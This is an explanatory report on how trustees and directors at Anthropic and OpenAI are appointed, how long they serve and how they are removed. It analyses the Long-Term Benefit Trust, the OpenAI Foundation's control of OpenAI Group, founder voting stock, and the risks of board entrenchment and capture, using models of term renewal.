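# Terms and turnover of the trustees and directors who govern frontier AI companies

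## What these governing bodies are and what entrenchment and capture mean

Frontier AI companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Two of the largest, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), give a handful of people other than the usual investors the formal power to choose the company's directors, who hire and fire its leaders. Five trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors, and the board of a nonprofit foundation chooses all of OpenAI's. Both companies adopted these arrangements so that someone could put the public interest ahead of profit when the two conflict. Whether anyone would do so depends partly on how trustees and directors get their seats, how long their terms last, and who can remove them.

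### Boards, public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

Delaware law governs both companies, as it does most large American corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a corporation's board of directors manages the business or directs those who do. In practice the board leaves daily work to managers, but it selects the chief executive, monitors their performance, and can dismiss them. Shareholders have no right to run the business, as the online law textbook Open Casebook explains. On most matters they influence the company through the directors they elect.

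Shareholders ordinarily elect directors at an annual meeting, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director at any time, with or without cause (misconduct or a similar ground). A company's charter, also called its certificate of incorporation, can change much of this. It can give the holders of a special class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only those holders can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's arrangement depends on this option.

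Shareholders can also sue directors for breach of duty, and companies often pay directors in stock. When Anthropic announced its structure in 2023, it said that all these mechanisms push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, are both public benefit corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors of such a for-profit company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. By contrast, directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other groups only as far as doing so serves shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

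The balancing duty is weak. A director satisfies it with any informed and disinterested decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment might approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough where that is less than 2%. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report of October 2026, gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion before Anthropic's stock market debut. At that valuation, $2 million buys about one part in 750,000 of the company. Shareholders in an unlisted company worth $500 billion would need $10 billion of stock to sue. A listing therefore makes the duty easier for shareholders to enforce. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them answerable to the public, and gave this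 as its reason for adding a trust.

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to hold the trustees to it. The Delaware statute that Counsel Stack reproduces makes such a trust valid even if no identifiable person stands to benefit, provided that the aim is attainable. Anthropic's trust exists for humanity's long-term benefit, but the trust agreement gives the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the trust.

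### Two chains of control

Anthropic's purpose trust is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which has seats for five trustees. Sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 ahead of its November stock market listing, the Trust holds a special class of shares that elects and removes a majority of the directors. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that this majority is four of seven. The directors oversee the managers, who work under Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Trustees advise the company's leaders but do not command them, so their main recourse if they dislike what managers are doing is to change the directors. Managers also sit on the board. Dario Amodei is a director, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is the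 chair. Together with five other co-founders, they hold just over half the votes for the remaining three seats. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust.

At OpenAI the chain starts with the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with no shareholders. Under the October 2025 structure outlined in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. The Group board oversees the managers under Sam Altman, the chief executive. The two boards are formally separate but have mostly the same members. Bret Taylor chairs both, and Altman sits on both. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment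 researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, who attend the Group board only as non-voting observers. Their committee gives the Foundation a more direct way to intervene. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or a delegate decides whether a new model is safe enough to release, but the committee has the authority to halt the release.

### Entrenchment and capture

Entrenchment means that members of a governing body, or a faction among them, stay in power even though the people they answer to would replace them, or because they answer to no one. Capture means that a governing body comes to serve those it should check, such as managers, investors or a government. Long service is not enough to show entrenchment, since shareholders may re-elect a director for twenty years because they like the results. A board can also agree with its chief executive without being captured, because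 the chief executive is sometimes right.

A hypothetical company has five directors, who elect their own successors to one-year terms. Three of them always vote together and re-elect one another each year by three votes to two. When one of the three wants to retire, that director stays long enough to vote in a like-minded replacement. The three refuse the chief executive's request to launch a product, an investor's offer of money in return for a seat, and a government official's request for a favor. Ten years later the faction still has its three votes. This board is entrenched, but nobody has captured it. Its refusals may all have been wise, but no one could remove the three if their judgment failed.

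A board can be captured without any of its members being entrenched. Suppose a board has five seats and one-year terms, the chief executive draws up the list of candidates, and no director may serve twice. After six years, thirty people have served, none for more than a year. All thirty voted as the chief executive wished, because the chief executive picked people who would, and because a director with a few months in the job had little to rely on besides the chief executive's views.

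With the board of thirty newcomers, the entrenched person is the chief executive. This is the harm capture does, since the only people able to dismiss the chief executive never will. The two boards need different remedies. A shareholder vote could dislodge the faction of three. A limit on years of service would help neither board, because the faction could pass its seats to allies and the board of newcomers already has the strictest limit possible. That board needs someone other than the chief executive to choose the candidates.

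Critics have made both complaints about real companies. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the license of the brand's Israeli licensee. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that these directors "couldn't easily be removed" however much damage they did, which is a charge of entrenchment. But in 2022 Unilever bypassed the directors and granted the licensee permanent rights, so their secure seats did not give them control of the decision.

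OpenAI has faced accusations of capture. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described its two boards as virtually identical and their members as largely deferring to Altman, and Fried said that Altman had selected the current board. Deference may reflect real agreement, so neither remark settles whether the boards are captured. Capture can also happen without threats or favors. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for foundation directors who also sit on the commercial board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

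Outsiders have trouble detecting entrenchment and capture. Entrenchment becomes visible when someone tries to remove a member and fails, and capture when a body's duty clearly conflicts with the wishes of those it supervises. A decade without either event is consistent with entrenchment, capture, or a board that is working well. The written rules are easier to inspect, and they at least show what each party could do.

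### Four questions about any seat

The same four questions apply to a trustee of the Trust, a director of OpenAI Group or a director of any other company.

1. Who appoints the member? Someone who controls the list of candidates may matter as much as someone who casts the votes, as the board of thirty newcomers illustrates.
2. For how long? The date on which a term ends can mislead. By default, a Delaware director stays in office until a successor is elected, unless the director resigns or is removed first, so an expired term does not by itself empty the seat.
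3. Who can remove the member early, and on what grounds? The answer need not match the answer on appointment. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a signed agreement on the restructuring, gives the Foundation's board the "sole" power to appoint Group directors but merely "the power" to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, by critics of the restructuring, treats the right to fire as one that others share.
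4. Who can change the rules? A one-year term offers little protection if the people it restrains can rewrite it, and a trustee whom nobody can remove is still vulnerable if somebody can dissolve the trust.

### Why a rule against one danger can worsen the other

Anyone who can easily remove a member of a governing body can influence how that member votes. A member whom nobody can remove is free to resist such pressure, but also to ignore legitimate complaints.

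Staggered boards, whose directors sit in groups with terms ending in different years, show most plainly how protection against capture can also entrench directors. If nine directors serve three-year terms and three seats come up each year, a hostile buyer with most of the votes has to win two annual elections to gain a majority of the board. This delay guards against capture by the buyer, but it also gives two years of protection to a complacent board that long-standing shareholders have good reason to replace. As the Reuters report notes, major American companies have largely moved to electing every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic, by contrast, plans to divide its board into three groups with three-year terms once most of the co-founders have left and their special voting stock is gone.

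Shorter terms can make it easier to remove independent trustees. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues present as a form of accountability because the trustees must reassess one another often. This works well if the trustees are independent, but if most of them have moved closer to management's view, they can use each renewal to drop a trustee who has not.

Fried's argument about Anthropic involves the same conflict. Under the rules in force before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried said this power makes the design workable because trustees do not want to be thrown out, so they will back off from anything investors strongly oppose. That should reassure anyone who worries about headstrong trustees, but not anyone who wants the trustees to stand up to investors, because a trustee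 who backs off whenever investors object is already partway to capture.

The conflict eases when someone outside the group that needs checking holds the power of removal. Anthropic's trustees can dismiss four directors, and Anthropic stated in July 2026 that the trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits. A director worried about losing one of those seats therefore has to satisfy people with no direct stake in the share price. The same difficulty then arises between the trustees and whoever can appoint, renew or remove them.

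## Who appoints trustees and directors

Frontier AI companies choose their most powerful trustees and directors in three ways. In a self-electing body, the sitting members choose their own successors. A company can also create a special share whose holder elects certain directors without needing the other shareholders' approval. At companies such as Meta, all the voting shareholders elect the directors, but a founder with more than half the votes decides the outcome alone.

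Anthropic combines all three methods. OpenAI combines self-election with special stock. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Seats | Who fills them | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, five seats | The sitting trustees | Majority vote, after consulting the company |
| Anthropic's board, four of seven seats | The Trust | Class T share |
| Anthropic's board, other three seats | Voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes in the co-founders' hands | Class F and Class A shares |
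| OpenAI Foundation's board | The sitting directors | Vote of the board |
| OpenAI Group's board, every seat | The OpenAI Foundation | Class N stock |
| Boards of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX | Voting shareholders, with one or two founders able to outvote the rest | Shares with extra votes |

### How the Trust chooses its members

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the directors spent a year searching for and interviewing candidates, and looked for strong character and an understanding of AI's risks and its effects on society. The trustees have since elected their own successors. Morley and colleagues compare this arrangement to the boards of hospitals and other commercial nonprofits.

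The trustees must still consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive on each appointment and consider their views, but they can appoint a candidate whom the chief executive opposes. They may be reluctant to do so because they rely on the company for information and resources. Their agreement with Anthropic lets them request whatever they reasonably need, but the company can refuse on certain grounds, such as the confidentiality of customer information or clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees who expect to ask for a lot therefore have some reason to pick colleagues whom the company likes.

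Under the final prospectus of November 2026, a majority of Anthropic's existing trustees appoints each new one, with advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of the company's board (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Three trustees were in office in October 2026 when the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined them, filling one of two open seats (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). If the rule counts only sitting trustees, two votes were enough to appoint Stubbs, who will vote on future appointments.

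Anthropic's directors chose the original five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have elected all later ones. How much the directors' choice still matters is debatable. Only one of the original five, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026, and a trustee like Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, hardly owes his reputation to Anthropic. On the other hand, a body that elects its own members can drift in a direction that nobody outside it chose, and outsiders who think the Trust needs an AI safety researcher have no vote. Anthropic's prospectus put AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but the four trustees in office that October had made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz remarked that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

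For a long time outsiders could not check the rules for appointing Anthropic's trustees and directors. In early October 2026, loops pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that the trust agreement was not public and might contain further conditions on who can become a trustee. The company's charter also referred to a private "Voting Agreement", which might have required the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. On October 22, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the Trust's provisions as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus, which included a section on its governance structure.

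The clearest published limit on who can serve as an Anthropic trustee is that trustees cannot hold equity in the company or share in its profits. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic said trustees are paid only for their time and service. This removes the most obvious reason to favor the share price over the mission. But the published wording concerns equity in Anthropic and does not mention shares in Amazon or Google, which together own more than a quarter of the company. The rule also did not stop one trustee from leaving in August 2026 for an executive job at Anthropic.

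### From one seat in five to four in seven

The Trust had far less power at the start. Anthropic wrote an early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents of its first large funding round in 2021, but the committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. That year the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust can hold. The stock let the trustees elect one of the five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event.

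Anthropic gave two reasons for moving slowly. The Trust was an experiment, and a gradual start left room to correct mistakes. The company also thought that a young firm works best with simple governance and few people to satisfy, and that checks become more valuable as its effects on society grow. The drawback was that directors the trustees had not chosen could outvote the trustees' appointees for about three years, while the company grew enormously. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, a month after the Trust's appointees became a majority.

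The board also had some influence over the timing. Under the charter of that period, the last increase took effect on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Public tallies put the total at $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the company had probably passed $6 billion years before the 2027 deadline. But the eight months began only when the board made its determination, so directors who stood to lose their majority could have delayed the change until May 2027 at the latest.

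The board grew before the Trust's appointees became a majority. According to Zinner, the Trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. With four seats of seven, as with three of five, the majority is a single seat, so one appointee who sides with the remaining directors can outvote the Trust's other appointees.

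A one-seat majority also disappears when one of its seats falls vacant. After a director appointed by the Trust resigned in May 2026, the board had three Trust appointees and three directors elected by shareholders. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, unless the chief executive had a conflict of interest or was not a director. While the seat was vacant, the Trust's appointees therefore could not outvote the other three directors if Dario Amodei was one of them and was free to break the tie.

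Zinner reports that one of the Trust's four seats still carries an additional approval requirement under the new rules. Whoever holds that approval right can block a candidate, which leaves the Trust with an unconditional choice over only three of the seven directors, less than a majority. How much this weakens the Trust depends on who holds the right and whether they can withhold approval for any reason. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, so the Trust does not necessarily have a free choice for all four seats.

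Class T has consisted of a single share since September 2026, when a reverse split replaced the 1,000 shares the Trust had held, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The number of shares does not affect the trustees' power, which comes from the charter. The share has no expiry date and no claim on profits. It also has no vote on general shareholder business, so the trustees cannot use it to influence the election of the other three directors.

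### The three seats that Anthropic's founders control

Before the listing, holders of common shares elected two of Anthropic's directors, and investors with preferred shares (which typically carry extra financial protections) elected one. Seats for investors are normal at start-ups. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a board seat as a concrete way for a venture capital firm to reduce its risk. Such firms often also own most of the votes, and controlling the board lets them influence who runs the company and whether to sell it. Anthropic created its investor seat in 2023, along with the Class T stock, to give investors direct representation "into the future."

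The November 2026 listing replaced these separate elections with a general shareholder vote for all three directors whom the Trust does not elect. The Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, and the Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry the other 49.9%. Investors can no longer fill a seat without the founders.

The co-founders hold the Class F share through a company called the Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its seven initial members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) points out that Mann is not among them. He therefore has no say in the vote, although Anthropic said that it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

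A majority of the seven directs all the Class F votes, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report. Four people can therefore decide who fills the three seats. If they back a nominee whom 80% of the Class A votes oppose, the nominee still wins with about 60.1% of the total, made up of the 50.1% from Class F and a fifth of the remaining 49.9%. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote." When the company filed its draft, it expected two of the seats to go to the Amodeis and had not yet named the third director.

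The founders' votes depend little on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares. Since 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of Anthropic, the seven together own roughly a tenth. Each founder could give away 98% of their Class A shares and keep a say over Class F, and selling more stock to the public does not dilute the 50.1%. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, by Zinner's figures, but their Class N stock carries no vote on directors.

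If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favor a candidate and 40% oppose, Class F adds 30.06 percentage points in favor and 20.04 against, Class A adds 29.94 and 19.96, and the final result is still 60 to 40. The Class A holders therefore decide the election. They include the founders, who can each vote their own Class A shares as they like.

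Such a deadlock is unlikely with seven members, because a yes-or-no vote among seven always produces a majority unless someone abstains. It becomes more likely if a founder leaves, since six can split evenly, or if the founders divide over several candidates for one seat. The founders have a strong reason to settle disagreements privately, because a deadlock lets outsiders choose. The rule applies only until the Class F share lapses, which happens after fewer than three founders remain in the LLC.

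Together, the Trust and the Founder LLC can elect every director, but neither can fill the other's seats. This limits the founders, who can win every general shareholder vote and still face a board majority chosen by the trustees.

### The nominating committee

Someone has to find candidates for director before anyone can vote on them. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, ordinarily expects independent directors to handle nominations, so that managers do not choose their own supervisors. It exempts "controlled companies", in which a single person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors.

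According to the Reuters report on KSL, the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and Anthropic used the exemption that comes with this status to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and governance committee. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. The exemption that benefited her thus comes from the votes of a body that Anthropic set up to be independent of management.

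The effect varies by seat. The founders decide the result for the three seats in the general election, so an independent committee could embarrass them by proposing someone else but could not change the outcome. The committee cannot elect anyone to the Trust's four seats, because only the trustees can vote the Class T share. Its members can still suggest names, and trustees with demanding jobs elsewhere may welcome suggestions. The committee also receives the advance notice of new trustees, so the president learns who is about to join the Trust while there is still time to object.

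### How OpenAI fills two boards with mostly the same people

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders to elect its directors, so its board fills its own seats, much as Anthropic's trustees do. The present board dates from November 2023, after the previous board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Fan and Nguyen recount that OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, with a new initial board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. The board was therefore formed as part of a deal to bring back the executive it would supervise. All three were still directors when OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025, though Summers resigned the next month.

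The Foundation elects all of OpenAI Group's directors through its Class N stock. (Anthropic's Class N is an unrelated class without such votes.) In October 2025, by OpenAI's account, the Foundation owned 26% of Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. In an ordinary shareholder vote, the others could have outvoted the Foundation by almost three to one. Under the Class N arrangement, their stakes count only toward removing directors, which a large majority of shareholders has a limited power of its own to do.

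The Foundation chooses the Group's directors, but most of them must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The Group board decides who meets this test. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects to that arrangement, and to OpenAI's practice of counting some directors as independent although they have ties to it through other organizations. The attorneys general of California and Delaware cannot nominate anyone, but Not For Private Gain reads the law and the agreements as allowing them to step in if the Foundation's directors appoint people who undermine the mission.

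Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation controls the business and so keeps the mission at the center. That control depends mainly on the right to appoint and replace directors, and most of the people who exercise that right sit on the board they appoint. After Summers left, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Zico Kolter also served on Group's board. OpenAI said that the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance" and let the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because a director who attends both boards' meetings knows what the company is doing, while a foundation board without such members might depend on whatever the managers chose to report.

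Not For Private Gain replies that the right to hire and fire Group directors would be powerful if held by people loyal only to the mission, but "effectively meaningless" if directors who serve on both boards put the company first. The attorneys general required annual training for the directors with two roles, so that they know which duties apply in which meeting. The training will probably help only directors who already want to keep the roles apart.

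The overlap has changed only slightly since. In October 2025 OpenAI promised that within a year a second Foundation director would give up voting on Group's board. By July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had added David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, to both boards. It announced their seats on the two boards together and presented both appointees as leaders who could help OpenAI serve more businesses and people. In September it appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board alone, which produced the promised second Foundation-only director without anyone having to leave Group's board.

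If nobody else has joined or left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on Group's board. That share has fallen from seven of eight (88%) to nine of eleven (82%). A majority is six votes, and only Kolter and Christiano are not on Group's board, so the Foundation needs the agreement of at least four people who are on it to replace a Group director. The nine also vote on their own Group seats when the Foundation chooses Group's directors.

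None of Anthropic's four trustees in office in October 2026 was also a director, so they had no board seats of their own to protect. The trust's Class T share also has no economic value. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so the Foundation becomes richer when the directors it chooses raise the company's value.

### Founders who outvote everyone else

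Shareholders elect the directors of Meta, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) at regular meetings. No trust or foundation has the right to choose these boards. All three companies have dual-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others, and the founders hold most of the shares with more votes.

At Meta and Alphabet, each share of the founders' class has ten votes and each ordinary voting share has one. If a founder owns a fraction *p* of all the voting shares, all of them ten-vote shares, and everyone else owns one-vote shares, the founder has 10*p* / (1 + 9*p*) of the votes, which is one half when *p* is one eleventh. Such a founder can therefore win every election with a little over 9% of the shares, even if all other shareholders vote the other way.

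In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held between 13% and 14% of Meta's shares but about 61% of its votes, enough to decide the annual election of directors by himself. If holders of 80% of the remaining votes opposed one of his nominees, the nominee would still receive 61% plus a fifth of the other 39%, or nearly 69%. A newspaper reader who saw only that total would take it for broad support.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin can elect Alphabet's board if they vote together. Each had roughly a quarter of the votes in 2025, and their combined share was slightly more than half. Neither is the chief executive, which matters for oversight because they can use their control of board elections to replace Sundar Pichai, who runs the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive and also controls the board elections, so a director who wanted to dismiss him would have to expect to lose the next one.

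SpaceX resembles Meta here. Before its stock market debut in June 2026, it adopted a dual-class structure that gave Elon Musk, its chief executive, shares with extra votes. According to the Reuters report on Ya Libnan, the offering concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan spreads the founders' power over seven people.

Investors have come to accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies going public that year, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.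 These returns don't show that founder control makes companies better, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on keeping the votes.

Anthropic's founders have a smaller voting majority than Zuckerberg has at Meta, but it is in one way more secure, because their Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however much stock Anthropic sells. A founder with ten-vote shares, such as Zuckerberg, loses voting power by selling them or when the company issues many new one-vote shares. However, the Anthropic founders' majority decides only three of the company's seven board seats, while Zuckerberg's decides all of Meta's.

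## How long a term lasts and what renewal does to it

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, but they can renew one another, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, has held a seat since 2023. As with most company directors, the length of a term determines how often a trustee comes up for review, and total service depends on how many times the trustee is renewed.

### Terms, term limits and staying on after a term ends

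A term is how long one election or appointment fills a seat. If the term is renewable, the same person can take the seat again when it ends. A term limit caps the number of terms or years one person may serve. An American president has a four-year term that voters can renew once, and it ends at noon on January 20 even if the successor is still undecided.

Directors of Delaware companies usually serve from one annual meeting to the next, but section 141(b) of the state's General Corporation Law keeps them in office until a successor is elected. If a company skips a meeting, its directors stay on as holdovers. After thirteen months without a meeting, and sometimes sooner, any shareholder or director can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to order one. The law does not limit re-election, but a company can do so in its charter or bylaws.

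A director can stay in office even after losing a vote. By default the candidate with the most votes wins, so a director who runs unopposed needs only one vote. Many large companies instead require a majority of the votes cast, but a sitting director who falls short still stays on because nobody else has won the seat. Some companies therefore have directors sign a resignation in advance that takes effect if they miss the required vote. Section 141(b) allows such a resignation to be irrevocable.

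Under section 141(d), a company can lengthen its directors' terms by dividing the board into two staggered groups with two-year terms or three with three-year terms. If one class of shares elects its own directors, as Anthropic's Class T does, the charter can also give those directors longer or shorter terms than the rest of the board.

These defaults do not cover the trustees, because the Trust is not a corporation. Their terms depend on the trust agreement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists that agreement among the 33 exhibits Anthropic published with its prospectus on October 26.

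### The trustees' one-year terms

Anthropic announced the one-year term in 2023 and kept it when the company went public. According to Zinner, the final prospectus of November 2026 makes the terms renewable and sets no term limit, so a trustee can serve for life if their colleagues keep agreeing to renew the term.

Morley and colleagues explained that the terms are short so that trustees face frequent peer review, but there are few peers, and some of them will usually have chosen the trustee they are reviewing. A trustee who serves ten years will face nine renewal decisions, none of which involves an outside reviewer. Each is made by at most four other trustees, or by five people if the trustee under review also votes.

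The trustees may also have to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each reappointment, if a reappointment counts as an appointment. The people the Trust supervises could then comment on every trustee every year, rather than once every five years as they would with five-year terms.

A decision not to renew a trustee's term can also go unnoticed. When the founding trustees Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson left in early 2026, after more than two years, Anthropic announced that they had "concluded their terms." There is no sign that their colleagues pushed either of them out, but Anthropic could have used the same words for a trustee whose colleagues had voted against renewal. Outsiders are more likely to ask questions when a trustee leaves midway through a one-year term.

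In an online discussion of the 2023 announcement, one reader objected that with one-year terms, the trustees might spend much of their time for the Trust looking for successors, since none of them works for it full-time. The reader added that the Trust might lose its institutional memory if terms did not overlap, and asked whether Anthropic had considered staggering them. The reply was that one year is typical for board-style positions, that members often stay much longer because they can be re-elected, and that the decision was now up to the trustees.

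### What renewal does to a one-year term

In a simple model, every trustee has the same chance *r* of renewal each year, renewal decisions are independent, and nobody leaves mid-term. A new trustee is certain to serve the first year, and serves a second with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. Expected service is therefore 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) years.

| Chance of renewal each year | Average service | Chance of serving more than ten years | New trustees needed each year for five seats | Average service with a limit of five terms |
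|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 0.1% | 2.5 | 1.9 years |
| 80% | 5 years | 11% | 1 | 3.4 years |
| 90% | 10 years | 35% | 0.5 | 4.1 years |

The worry about search time is justified only if renewal is uncertain. If each trustee had a 50% chance of renewal, the trustees would have to find a new colleague about every five months. With a 90% chance, they would need one every two years, a modest task even for people with other jobs.

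Institutional memory is also fairly safe in this model. Even if all five terms ended on the same day, the chance that all five trustees would leave is 1 in 32 when *r* is 50% and 1 in 3,125 when *r* is 80%. Real departures are less independent than the model assumes. A dispute can cause several members to leave at once, as happened on OpenAI's board in November 2023, and staggered terms would not stop trustees from resigning in protest.

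As the last column shows, a limit of five terms hardly affects a body that replaces half its members each year, but it cuts average service from ten years to about four on a body that reappoints 90% of them. If annual review has become a formality, a limit would therefore constrain trustees more than another review would. It would also force out good trustees, and the Trust might struggle to replace them in a field as new as AI governance.

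Boards with very different term lengths can have the same average service. A board with three-year terms and a 70% chance of renewal also keeps its members for ten years on average, since 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10. The model is crude, because *r* probably changes the longer a trustee serves. Colleagues may find it awkward to drop someone after six renewals, and trustees may tire of the job. Still, the result is a reason to judge the Trust by how often it renews its trustees rather than by its one-year terms.

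### How quickly a majority can drop a minority

The length of a term matters more when members are in conflict. In a hypothetical body of five that elects its own members by majority vote, three allies oppose two dissenters. Nobody can remove a member mid-term, every member votes on every renewal (including their own), the allies stay united, and nobody resigns.

With one-year terms, both dissenters come up for renewal within twelve months. The allies vote against each of them and fill the two seats with people they prefer. This works even if the two terms end on different days.

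Now suppose members serve five-year terms and one seat expires each year. The allies can finish only when the later of the dissenters' two seats expires. The dissenters could hold any two of the five seats, which gives ten equally likely pairs. The later seat expires in year two for one of these pairs, in year three for two, in year four for three, and in year five for four. The average is (2 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 5 × 4)/10, or four years.

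On a self-electing body, staggered terms give the minority time to persuade others. In four years the dissenters might win over one of the three allies, which is all they need. On a board that shareholders elect, staggering instead protects the sitting majority against the voters, but a self-electing body has no outside voters. The drawback is that a trustee who turns out to be lazy or unsuitable can also stay for up to five years.

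If members cannot vote on their own renewal, a dissenter loses by three votes to one, but an ally gets only a two-two tie. If a tie ends the ally's service, each side has two members left, and the next member up for renewal, from either side, loses by two votes to one. The order in which terms expire then largely determines which faction wins. If a tie leaves the ally in place until the body elects a successor, the three allies keep their majority and can drop the dissenters as before.

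The Trust had four trustees when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. If renewal takes a majority of the trustees in office, including the one under review, it needs three votes, so two opponents can end a colleague's service by withholding their votes. But if a trustee stays until the others appoint a successor, opponents need three votes to appoint one. The published rule on appointments is consistent with either arrangement for renewals.

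### Directors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's directors do not yet have staggered terms but will later, according to a Reuters report on KSL. Shareholder-elected directors on a Delaware board without staggered terms normally stand for election every year. At Anthropic, this applies to the three seats filled by the general vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei can keep their seats as long as two of the other five founders in the Founder LLC vote with them, so the annual election depends mainly on whether the founders still agree.

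The charter can set the terms of the Trust's four directors separately, but the length of those terms matters less because the Trust can generally remove these directors before their terms end.

One of the four seats is an exception because it requires additional approval. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, when the Trust nominates someone for this seat, or wants to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote.

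Combined with the Delaware rule on holdovers, this veto could let the committee and the employees keep the director in that seat after the trustees want someone else. If the director's term ends, the committee rejects the trustees' candidate, and the employees side with the committee, there is no successor. By default the old director then stays, unless the charter ends the director's service in some other way.

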